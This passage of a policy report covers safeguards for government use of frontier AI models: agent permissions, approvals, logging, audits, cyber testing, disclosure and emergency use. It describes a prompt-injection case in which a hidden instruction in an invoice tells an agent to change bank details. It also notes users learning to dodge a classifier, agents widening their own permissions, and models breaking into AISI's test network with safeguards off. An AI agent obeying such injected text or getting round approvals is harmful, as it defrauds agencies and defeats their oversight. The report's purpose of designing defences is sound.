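A third arrangement would require fewer people to read exchanges. The vendor's classifier runs automatically, and the system encrypts and stores each exchange it flags. Opening a stored exchange requires two keys, one held by the inspector general and the other by a cleared reviewer from the vendor. The vendor's managers receive only the numbers of flags and confirmed breaches. This is probably enough for ordinary office work. For surveillance and targeting, reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged exchanges, because a skilled user will learn to avoid triggering the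 classifier.

### Permissions for AI agents

A filter on answers does little to control an agent, which can cause harm through a series of ordinary actions. A single request to "clear the backlog of duplicate suppliers" might lead an agent to open the supplier register, match names, delete 600 records and email the firms. If it mistakes two companies called Miller & Sons for one, it will delete a genuine supplier.

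An agent may also take instructions from the wrong person. It reads documents as text, and a fraudster can hide a sentence in an invoice telling it to change the bank details on file. This attack is known as prompt injection, and no filter stops it every time. The dependable defence is to withhold the power to change bank details. The agreement, or the order under it, should therefore set out each agent's permissions. For an agent that checks invoices, the entry might read:

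- Tools: read invoices and purchase orders, and draft emails. No web browsing, and no running of code.
- Credentials: its own account, with read-only access to the payments system and a password that expires each evening. The password stays in separate software, so the model can't reveal it.
- Limits: 2,000 invoices and $300 of model usage a day, after which the agent stops.
- Approval: a named finance officer approves every email to a supplier and every request to hold a payment.
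- Off switch: the duty officer can stop the agent and cancel its credentials without calling the vendor.

The off switch is consistent with NSPM-11, which restricts companies' and adversaries' power to disable a system but not the government's. The memorandum requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". An agency that can't stop its own agent outside working hours hardly meets that standard.

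Approval works only if the official has time to consider each request. A finance officer who receives 400 requests a day will soon approve them all by habit, and the agent will effectively be acting alone. The agency should reserve approval for actions that are hard to undo or that affect people outside the office, such as payments, deletions and outgoing messages. An agent can read an invoice without approval. The agency should also prevent agents from widening their own permissions, or getting around them by passing a job to an agent with broader ones.

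An approving officer needs to know what the agent has already done. According to Zava, GSA's final clause requires a summary of an agent's steps and sources, as far as the system records them, and warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The reason a model gives for holding a payment may have little to do with how it chose that payment. A finance officer should therefore check the invoice itself before approving the hold.

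## Oversight: approval, records, audit and reporting

A finance officer who checks an invoice can stop one wrong payment, but her check won't show whether the agency should have given the task to a model or how often the model was wrong last year. Other people have to answer those questions, some before she starts work and some long afterwards.

Suppose a benefits agency wants a model to read new medical reports on people who receive disability pensions and recommend whose payments should stop. An examiner makes each final decision. One recommendation concerns a former roofer with a damaged spine. The agency might catch a mistake in his case when officials approve the tool, when the examiner reviews the recommendation, when an auditor checks the records, or when someone outside the agency hears about it.

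### Approval before use

For US civilian agencies, the rules on approval come from M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo presumes that 15 categories of use qualify. They include deciding who keeps a benefit, screening job applicants and identifying criminal suspects, so the pension tool clearly falls under the rules. For a high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

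- test the tool before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions;
- write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights;
- monitor it for errors and harm;
- train the staff who act on its output;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
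- take feedback from users and the public.

An agency usually can't inspect a frontier model's code. When it can't, it may test the model by sending it questions and checking the answers. GSA's March 2026 draft clause would also have required the contractor to hand over existing documentation that the agency needs for its impact assessment.

An independent reviewer inside the agency, who took no part in developing the tool, comments on the assessment. A named official then signs to accept the risk. Both rely on what the programme office has written. If the office tested the model on typed reports but doctors send in scans of handwritten notes, the reviewer and official will approve a tool that nobody has tested on such scans.

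Agencies can also avoid the practices. The chief AI officer may waive one in writing if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver annually and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. The practices also don't apply if an official decides that a use in one of the 15 categories isn't high-impact.

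Agencies have decided that uses presumed high-impact are not high-impact far more often than they have used waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found very few waivers, one of which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. Agencies labelled 110 uses "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many of them explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact either, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports.

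The benefits agency could make the same argument, since an examiner decides every case. OMB's memo partly rules it out, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test is clearer, but it would also cover a search tool that only finds the roofer's file. To settle the matter, the agency could have examiners decide some cases without seeing the recommendation and compare the results. If examiners who see the recommendations stop noticeably more pensions than those who don't, the model is shaping the decisions.

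### What the inventories show

Most agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses and classed 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the high-impact uses (Government Executive, 2026).

In the 2025 inventories, more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An agency may have a safeguard in place even if it left the field blank. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required safeguards or stop the use. Brookings found little sign of a widespread move to less strict labels. Of the riskier uses that it could match between 2024 and 2025, 85% kept the stricter label, though agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement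 uses at the Justice Department.

The deadline had some effect. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or ended every use that fell short, and Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The Energy Department instead relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update, although a partial government shutdown had disrupted Homeland Security for more than 50 days.

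Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a number-plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been in use since September 2025, and deleted every field about its safeguards. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a traveller identity tool without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published. A translation tool for immigration interviews ran for about a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed.

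Outsiders can't tell from these entries whether the department stopped applying the safeguards or only stopped documenting them. An access agreement can make relabelling harder by classifying the use as high-impact and including the seven practices in its terms. A manager who wanted to drop a practice would then need an amendment, and the vendor would know about it. The roofer gains little from the memo itself, which "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

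M-25-21 exempts national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, weapons, military command and classified information. Intelligence agencies need not follow the high-impact practices or publish an inventory. The Pentagon need not list individual uses, but its ordinary office systems must still follow the practices. If it uses a model to screen civilian job applicants, the practices may apply without the tool appearing in any public inventory. For the exempt systems, NSPM-11 requires officials to review key guidance every year, according to the White House, but it sets out no comparable list of practices.

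### Human review during use

The examiner sees the model's recommendation and the roofer's file. If she has 60 files to finish in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each, and his medical report may run to 40 pages. She will probably read the model's summary and agree with it.

Some officials think even this much review takes too much staff time. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, said at an event that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let agents work alone only if they had minimal privileges and the network was monitored continuously. At the same event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection favoured human review and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun.

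Network monitoring would not detect that a model had misread a spinal scan, though Rojas has a point about the workload. The benefits agency could save time more safely by continuing payments without review when the model recommends it, and having examiners review only the cases where it recommends stopping them. If those are one case in ten, each examiner would have six files a day and 80 minutes for each. The agency would pay some pensions for longer than it should, but that is a smaller harm than cutting off a disabled man by mistake.

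Managers also need to know whether the review works. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about AI laboratories, argue that the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. For the pension tool, the equivalent is how often examiners reject a recommendation. A very low rate could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. The agency can find out which by adding invented cases with recommendations it knows are wrong. If an examiner approves 40 out of 50 of these, her signature on the roofer's case is little evidence that she checked it.

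### What a useful log holds

The law requires fewer records than an auditor would want. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. A prompt or answer probably becomes one if staff save it in an agency system and use it for official business. Material that stays on the vendor's platform, or a log that an employee keeps only for "personal convenience", may not count. Will (2026) reported on the guidance in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

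The recommendation about the roofer would probably qualify, because the examiner relied on it. But the agency may be able to treat some of the material behind it as "intermediary" and destroy it once the next record exists. If only a letter ending his pension is left, neither he nor a judge can work out what went wrong, so the agreement should require a fuller log.

| Log entry | What an auditor can do with it |
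|---|---|
| Person or agent that made the request, and the time | Find accounts that belong to nobody in the unit |
| Case number and approved purpose | Separate a pension review from curiosity about a neighbour |
| Full request and the documents supplied | Check whether the model received the surgeon's letter |
| Exact model version, system prompt and filters | Run the case again on the same system |
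| Full answer, sources and any refusal | Find a diagnosis that appears in no document |
| Actions in other systems | Trace and reverse a stopped payment |
| Examiner's decision, reasons and time spent | See whether anyone really reviewed the case |

GSA's draft covers part of this list. The contractor would have to provide tools for keeping detailed records of how the system processes government data. The system would have to summarise its steps, identify which model handled a request, and link to its sources with the relevant excerpts. The agency has to add the examiner's side of the record. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing any reasoning, so a model's visible reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached an answer.

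A complete log contains many medical records, so the agency should record who opens it. The agency should also prevent examiners and their managers from editing the log, and keep each entry until every appeal deadline has passed. The draft requires contractors to preserve relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, but a pension dispute can easily last longer.

### Audit after the event

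Auditors can't reread every case. Suppose they check 300 cases drawn at random from a million and find no violations. If 1% of all the cases broke the rules, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 1%, which could still mean nearly 10,000 violations in the million cases.

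If a sample contains no violations, dividing three by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit on the violation rate. To show with the same confidence that there were fewer than 100 violations in a million cases, the auditors would need a clean sample of about 30,000. The calculation also assumes that they recognise every violation in the sample. If they miss half, the limit for the 300-case sample rises to about 2%, or 20,000 in a million cases.

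A random sample can easily miss a single offender. If one employee used the tool 200 times to look up his neighbours, a random sample of 300 from a million requests would have about a 6% chance of including any of those searches. Auditors should also pick out suspicious cases, such as requests without a valid case number, bursts of activity at night, and decisions that the agency reversed on appeal. Auditors can't use these cases to estimate the overall rate of misuse, because they didn't choose them at random.

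These oversight measures don't work if some requests are never logged. An auditor can check for missing requests by comparing the log with the vendor's bill, which is based on a separate count of usage. If the vendor charged for 1.2 million requests and the log shows only one million, someone has to account for the other 200,000.

### Reports when something goes wrong

GSA's March draft gave contractors 72 hours after discovering a confirmed or suspected incident to notify CISA and the contracting officer, and required daily updates until they resolved it. This suits a security breach such as a stolen password, but a model's misreading of 900 medical reports may not look like an incident, because nobody broke in. The draft also put the reporting duty on the contractor, although the agency will usually learn of a wrong decision first.

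The person most affected may be the last to know. The roofer can't challenge the model's reading of his scan if the letter doesn't mention a model. In practice, agencies have been patchy about appeals. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses, and Homeland Security marked appeals "not applicable" for an airport screening tool. An access agreement could fill both gaps:

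> If the agency finds that the model contributed to a wrong decision against a person, it shall correct the decision and tell that person within ten working days. It shall report the error to the inspector general and, without personal details, to the vendor.

The vendor needs the report because the same fault may affect other customers. The agency should also look for similar cases, since a model that misread one kind of scan has probably misread others like it.

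### Who can look in from outside

A secret agreement limits the number of people who can check it, but some outside overseers can read classified material.

| Overseer | Role | Access to a classified agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Audits and investigates the agency from within, with legal independence | Generally yes; the defense secretary can block some audits but must explain this to Congress |
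| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Audits agencies for Congress | Often, though intelligence agencies have resisted its requests |
| Congressional committees | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas and set budgets | Yes for the defence and intelligence committees, if officials hand it over |
| Courts | Decide cases that someone brings | Sometimes; the government can claim that the evidence is a state secret |
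| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Reviews counterterrorism programmes | Yes, for programmes within its remit |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | Senior judge who oversees the use of surveillance powers | Yes, where it bears on those powers |
| Intelligence and Security Committee (UK) | Members of Parliament and peers who oversee the intelligence agencies | Usually, though ministers can withhold some material |

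Inspectors general are the most useful of these for routine checks, because they can see individual cases. Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* describes an audit in which Homeland Security's inspector general recommended that the privacy office formally track the reviews it was supposed to carry out. But a president can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

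In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. This left one member, and the board needs three for a quorum. An agreement that relies on the board should therefore name a substitute for any period when it can't act.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can compare agencies and recommend changes, but it can't require agencies to make them. FedScoop reports that GAO found the Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory only in spring 2026, although the agency had used AI since at least 2021.

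In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner could examine how GCHQ uses a model to process intercepted messages, but a tool for administering pensions is outside his remit. The nearest equivalent to the American inventory for such tools is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. It requires central government departments to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with the public. The standard has exemptions for national security, and a published record doesn't give anyone a right of appeal.

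### Secrecy and publication

Officials have good reasons to withhold some terms. A foreign intelligence service could learn from an agreement which networks run a model and which tasks depend on it. A list of blocked requests would show a dishonest employee what the filters detect. Vendors also want to keep other customers from learning about discounts, though this is a much weaker reason when taxpayers are paying.

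Other terms would be of little use to an enemy, such as a ban on using a model to profile Americans or a requirement that an inspector general read the logs. Citizens need to know about such terms, because they can't object to a limit that is too loose if they have never seen it. Publishing them would also help other agencies copy good clauses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that four agencies, including the Pentagon, don't systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, and contract terms are among those lessons.

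A public summary with a classified annex can serve both needs. The summary would name the agency, the permitted purposes, the prohibitions, the legal basis and the overseers. The annex would hold the network details, the filter settings and any purpose that would reveal an operation. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar split for decisions at AI laboratories, where a supervisor would read the full record and the public a summary. They would let a record's content be kept secret, but not the fact that the record exists. A few agreements might need an exception, because naming the agency and the vendor together would reveal a covert programme. The intelligence committees should still receive those agreements in full.

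Readers should at least be able to tell when a public document has gaps. The Justice Department, for instance, acknowledges that its AI inventory is incomplete because it withheld some information, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

A summary may also be more reassuring than the contract it describes, as OpenAI's account of its red lines was. The inspector general, who can read both, should certify that the summary includes every exception that would change its meaning, and recertify it after each amendment.

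The duty to publish should depend on whether officials get to use a model, not on what the parties call their deal. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that British officials describe their partnerships with AI vendors as "collaborations" rather than "procurement". A rule that covered only procurement contracts could miss these partnerships.

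## Cyber defence and emergency response

A benefits agency can usually wait a week for impact assessments and sign-offs before it stops a pension, but a hospital can't while attackers are encrypting its patient records, and neither can a town below a failing dam. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). An agreement for cyber defence or emergency response therefore has to let officials start quickly. It also needs a fixed end, or the emergency permission may become the normal one.

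### Why a flaw serves both sides

A state cyber office that protects county hospitals, for example, can give a model the code of a patient-record system and ask it to find flaws, such as a login page that an attacker can trick into running commands. If a suspicious program turns up on a nurse's computer, the model can work out what the program does and which server it contacts. The model can also write a fix and test it on a copy of the system.

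Searching for flaws is the riskiest of these tasks, because an attacker can use the same results. To prove that the login page is faulty, the model usually has to write an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to get in. The hospital's engineers need the exploit to check their repair, but anyone else who gets hold of it can use it against any hospital that hasn't made the repair. An attacker can also learn about the flaw from the repair itself, by comparing the old and new versions of the software.

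According to the security company MindFort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws during testing and combined them in one attack. OpenAI reported both to the software's maintainers. An intelligence agency that found the same flaws might have preferred to keep them secret.

Since filters can't reliably tell attack from defence, vendors also give some customers more access than others. OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI reports that Astra, as offered to everyone else, refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A trusted government team may have many of these refusals switched off, in which case the agreement has to set the limits that the filters set for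 other customers.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested what OpenAI's strongest models can do without those refusals. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, in every completed run.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture. The company's office, management and research systems each had separate accounts, and security software watched the computers for attacks. AISI's earlier networks included a deliberate weak path for the models to find, but this one did not.

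Each model started on one computer with hacking tools and a network connection, but no login for the company's Windows systems. AISI told it only the goal, which was to recover the scrambled password of the research systems' main administrator and so gain control of those systems. The models did original security research, testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
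|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network.

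Several conditions helped the models. No security team was watching for them, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could skip the outer computers. The network was also unusual in having no cloud services, real users or neglected old machines. Careless users and neglected machines generally make break-ins easier, so real companies may be less secure than Zero Energy in some respects.

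AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. They are a better guide to what a government team could do if the vendor relaxed those safeguards for it.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI uses that rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. But the models still fail at many tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that the security firm Irregular did with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

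At $168 a run, cost hardly limits how many networks an agency can enter, so the agreement needs to set that limit.

### Whose systems the agency may test

Entering a computer without authority is a crime in the United States and Britain. American law exempts authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but a state's cyber office may be neither. The operator's consent makes it lawful for such an office to test a system by breaking into it.

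A hospital can consent to a test of its own servers, but not of systems belonging to the cloud company that stores its records or the firm that services its scanners remotely. The consent should therefore list each system covered and be signed by someone who controls it. It should also give an end date, rule out dangerous methods (such as anything that could restart a ventilator) and include a phone number for stopping the test. The model's agent should be technically unable to reach any system that isn't on the list.

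During an attack, the person authorised to give consent may be asleep or locked out of her email. The office can avoid this problem by collecting consent in advance. For example, a hospital could sign in January, and its consent would take effect when its duty manager phoned for help and lapse 14 days later unless the hospital renewed it.

Investigators may also want to follow the attackers into other people's computers. The malicious program on the nurse's machine might connect to a dentist's server in Ohio that the attackers have taken over without the dentist's knowledge. The hospital's consent doesn't cover that server. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission before it removed attackers' programs from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners. An access agreement should require a court's permission before investigators enter any system whose operator hasn't consented.

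### Who holds the findings, and for how long

Attackers would want a list of unrepaired flaws in forty hospitals' systems, so the office should let only named staff see it, store the exploits separately, and delete each exploit after checking the repair. The vendor's logs may also contain the list and the exploits, so the same rules should apply to the logs.

The agreement also needs deadlines for disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details, but only seven if attackers are already using it. A contract could adapt this:

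> The agency shall tell the operator about a serious flaw within one working day of confirming it, and the maker of the software within three working days. It shall publish the flaw 90 days after telling the maker. If attackers are already using the flaw, the agency shall immediately warn every operator it knows to be at risk.

A 90-day deadline for repairs may be too long if another team with a similar model can find the same flaw a week later. But a shorter deadline can backfire, because many important programs depend on one or two volunteers, who can't repair 60 flaws in a month. The agency should therefore confirm each flaw before reporting it and include a proposed repair, which the model can draft.

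An agreement with an agency such as CISA, which has no mandate to attack foreign networks, can ban offensive use. The NSA and Cyber Command do both defensive and offensive work, so their offensive teams should have a separate agreement and separate accounts. A senior official should approve each offensive operation under the law that authorises it.

Offensive work can also protect people. After FBI agents got inside the Hive ransomware gang's network in 2022, they gave decryption keys to more than 300 victims who were under attack. This is a good reason to allow some operations with separate approval, but it doesn't justify giving an offensive team the flaws that a hospital let the government find in its systems. If hospitals learned that this had happened, many would stop asking for help.

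### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government decides whether to disclose or keep a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the interests that agencies have in the flaw, such as protecting American networks or spying on foreign ones. Under rules that the White House published in 2017, the process works as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
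2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, they have seven business days to discuss it. If that fails, a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies votes, and an agency that loses can take the matter to the National Security Council.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the software's maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

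Keeping a software flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA kept one in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in April 2017. A month later, attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had issued a repair in March, but this late disclosure didn't protect the many organisations that hadn't installed it.

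The process was built for a small number of flaws. In 2023 the government disclosed 39, including ten that it had first reviewed in earlier years. It didn't publish how many it kept secret. If an agency's model finds 500 flaws in a month, officials will struggle to weigh each one. The access agreement can reduce the work by committing the agency to recommend disclosure of every flaw it finds while working with an operator's consent.

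A contract can also accidentally exclude flaws from the review process. The 2017 rules exempt a flaw when an agreement with a private or foreign partner restricts what the government may do with it. A vendor's standard confidentiality clause might count as such a restriction, so the access agreement should state that nothing in it prevents the government from reviewing or disclosing a flaw.

GCHQ runs a similar process in Britain. It starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees it. The US process rests mainly on presidential policy.

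### When the vendor makes the discovery

None of these rules covers what a company should do with flaws it finds itself. This question became pressing in December 2026 for encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank details and private messages secret.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

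The later discoveries did concern encryption in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

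Two days earlier, The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The request came weeks before the story, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, and that it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it didn't say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

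The case for secrecy is stronger for a method of breaking encryption than for an ordinary software flaw. A maker can often repair a program in days, but replacing a type of encryption across the internet takes years. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work.

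The companies reply that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The NSA could also exploit a secret weakness for its own spying. It has publicly urged operators of sensitive government networks to switch to new encryption immediately, which suggests a defensive aim, but outsiders can't check whether it is also using the findings to spy.

Secrecy also made the public warnings confusing. In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director found no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA alone issued a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Both could be true, since a significant threat may still be years away. But nobody had named the affected standards, and *OpenAI,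 Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

An access agreement could set out how the two sides will handle the next discovery:

- The vendor reports a serious weakness to two agencies, at least one of which does no spying.
- A named official makes any request for a pause in writing, with reasons and an end date no more than 60 days away.
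- The vendor may refuse, and the agency may not punish it through its contracts.
- Both sides agree on a date for telling the public which systems need replacing, even if the method stays secret.

These terms would create a record of what officials asked for and prevent a temporary pause from continuing by default, without giving the government the power to stop research.

### What models do in a disaster

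Emergency managers have used AI for more modest work. In 2024 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) tested a language model to help local governments draft plans for reducing the damage from future disasters. Some American emergency call centres use AI voice agents to answer their non-emergency lines. After the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, volunteers used small language models to extract addresses from posts by people trapped under rubble, then mapped the addresses for rescuers.

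A frontier model could do the Turkish volunteers' job with less preparation and in more languages. It could also summarise hundreds of field reports for a commander with ten minutes to read them. But if two districts have an Atatürk Street, the model may send a crew to the wrong one. The agreement should let the model sort and translate calls for help, but require a dispatcher to confirm the location and decide where crews go. It should also forbid the model from closing a call or marking one as a duplicate by itself.

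### Emergency statutes

Emergency statutes give officials money and powers they lack in normal times. The main American one is the Stafford Act of 1988. In Britain, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary law.

| | Stafford Act | Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The president, usually at the request of a governor or tribal leader | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would take too long |
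| Main test | The disaster is beyond what state and local governments can handle | An emergency threatens serious damage, and existing law may be too slow or too weak |
| What it allows | Federal money, supplies and staff | Temporary regulations, which can't amend the Human Rights Act |
| When it ends | No fixed date | After 30 days at most, and seven days after the regulations go to Parliament unless both Houses approve them |

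Neither statute mentions frontier models or gives an agency general permission to search people's records with one. The legal-basis field still has to cite the power that authorises each task, such as section 408 of the Stafford Act for giving money to households.

These statutes also make poor triggers on their own. British ministers didn't use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so a permission that depended on it might never start. Councils and emergency services usually respond to floods under their ordinary duties, including those in Part 1 of the same Act. An AI permission tied to Stafford Act declarations could instead last too long, since the federal disaster declarations for Covid-19 ran for more than three years.

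### Trigger and expiry

The agreement should therefore have its own trigger and its own end date:

> This permission starts when the governor or a county emergency manager declares an emergency in writing. It covers only the tasks in Annex C, within the affected counties, and ends after 14 days. The governor may renew it twice, giving written reasons each time. Any later use needs the ordinary approval.

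A county emergency manager can act within minutes, long before a president can. But if declaring an emergency gives her office a tool it has wanted for months, she has a reason to declare one too readily. Requiring her to notify the state's auditor the same day would discourage this without slowing the response.

The permission should move checks to before the emergency and drop as few of them as possible. In a quiet month, the county can train staff to use the model and test it on recordings of old calls, including calls from people who are shouting or speaking Spanish. During a flood, the county then only has to decide whether to switch the model on.

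### Victims' data

People asking for rescue reveal things they would normally keep from the government. A woman stranded on a roof by a flood may say where she is, that her son is ill and that her husband has no visa. If an immigration agency could later use the same model to search those calls, some families would not call during the next flood.

Carelessness is also a risk. In 2019 Homeland Security's inspector general found that FEMA had shared unnecessary personal data on 2.3 million disaster survivors, including some people's bank details, with a contractor hired to arrange hotel rooms.

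The agreement should limit use of the data to rescue, shelter, aid and checks for fraud in aid claims, and ban its use for immigration enforcement or unrelated police work. A court could still order the agency to hand over records, so deleting data early gives better protection, but not all of it can be deleted when the emergency ends. Under the Stafford Act, people have 60 days to appeal a decision on federal aid, so the agency should keep the records behind each decision until any appeal is over. It can delete location data from rescue calls much sooner, once it has copied what the later review needs, with names removed.

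### If the model fails

A disaster can knock out power lines and phone masts, cutting off a cloud-based model just when people need it. Every county in the region may also send requests at once. The agreement should guarantee capacity for emergency accounts, and the agency should be able to keep working without the model. Dispatchers could keep a printed street index and practise using it twice a year. A smaller open-weight model on a laptop could handle translation, though staff would have to test it separately.

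Cyber defenders also need a fallback because attackers who have taken over a hospital's network may be able to read staff messages to the model or use staff accounts. The state cyber office should work from its own computers and agree with the hospital on a way to talk by phone.

### The review afterwards

Within 60 days after the permission ends, people who didn't run the response should compare the model's work with what happened. They could check every call the model ranked as low priority to see whether anyone was hurt while waiting. They should also look for people who never appear in the logs because their phones were dead or the voice agent didn't understand them. Hospital admissions and door-to-door surveys can help find them.

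After a cyber emergency, the reviewers should check that the operator's consent covered every system the model entered, and that the office reported each flaw on time. If they find that the agency kept using the model after the permission ended, the vendor should suspend the emergency account until a senior official explains why. The agency should still be able to apply to make a useful task permanent, but only under the normal rules and with the review attached.

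## Law enforcement and intelligence

Unlike people who call for rescue, the people whom police and intelligence agencies study may not want to be found, and often don't know that anyone is looking. Police and intelligence agencies may put the same phone records into the same model, but under different laws.

| | Police | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Usual aim | Find out who committed a crime and prove it in court | Learn what foreign governments and groups are doing |
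| What the law requires first | Suspicion of a particular person, and a warrant for most searches | A foreign intelligence purpose, and a court order for some methods |
| Who checks the work | A judge beforehand, and the defence at trial | Mostly government lawyers, with a secret court for some programmes |
| Whether the person finds out | Usually, if prosecutors bring charges | Rarely |
| Typical harm from an error | A wrongful search, arrest or conviction | Secret monitoring or a place on a watchlist |

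The FBI does both law enforcement and intelligence work, so an agreement with it needs a separate specification for each. Otherwise, an agent who couldn't get a warrant for a search in a fraud case might run the same search by calling it intelligence work.

### From a model's answer to an arrest

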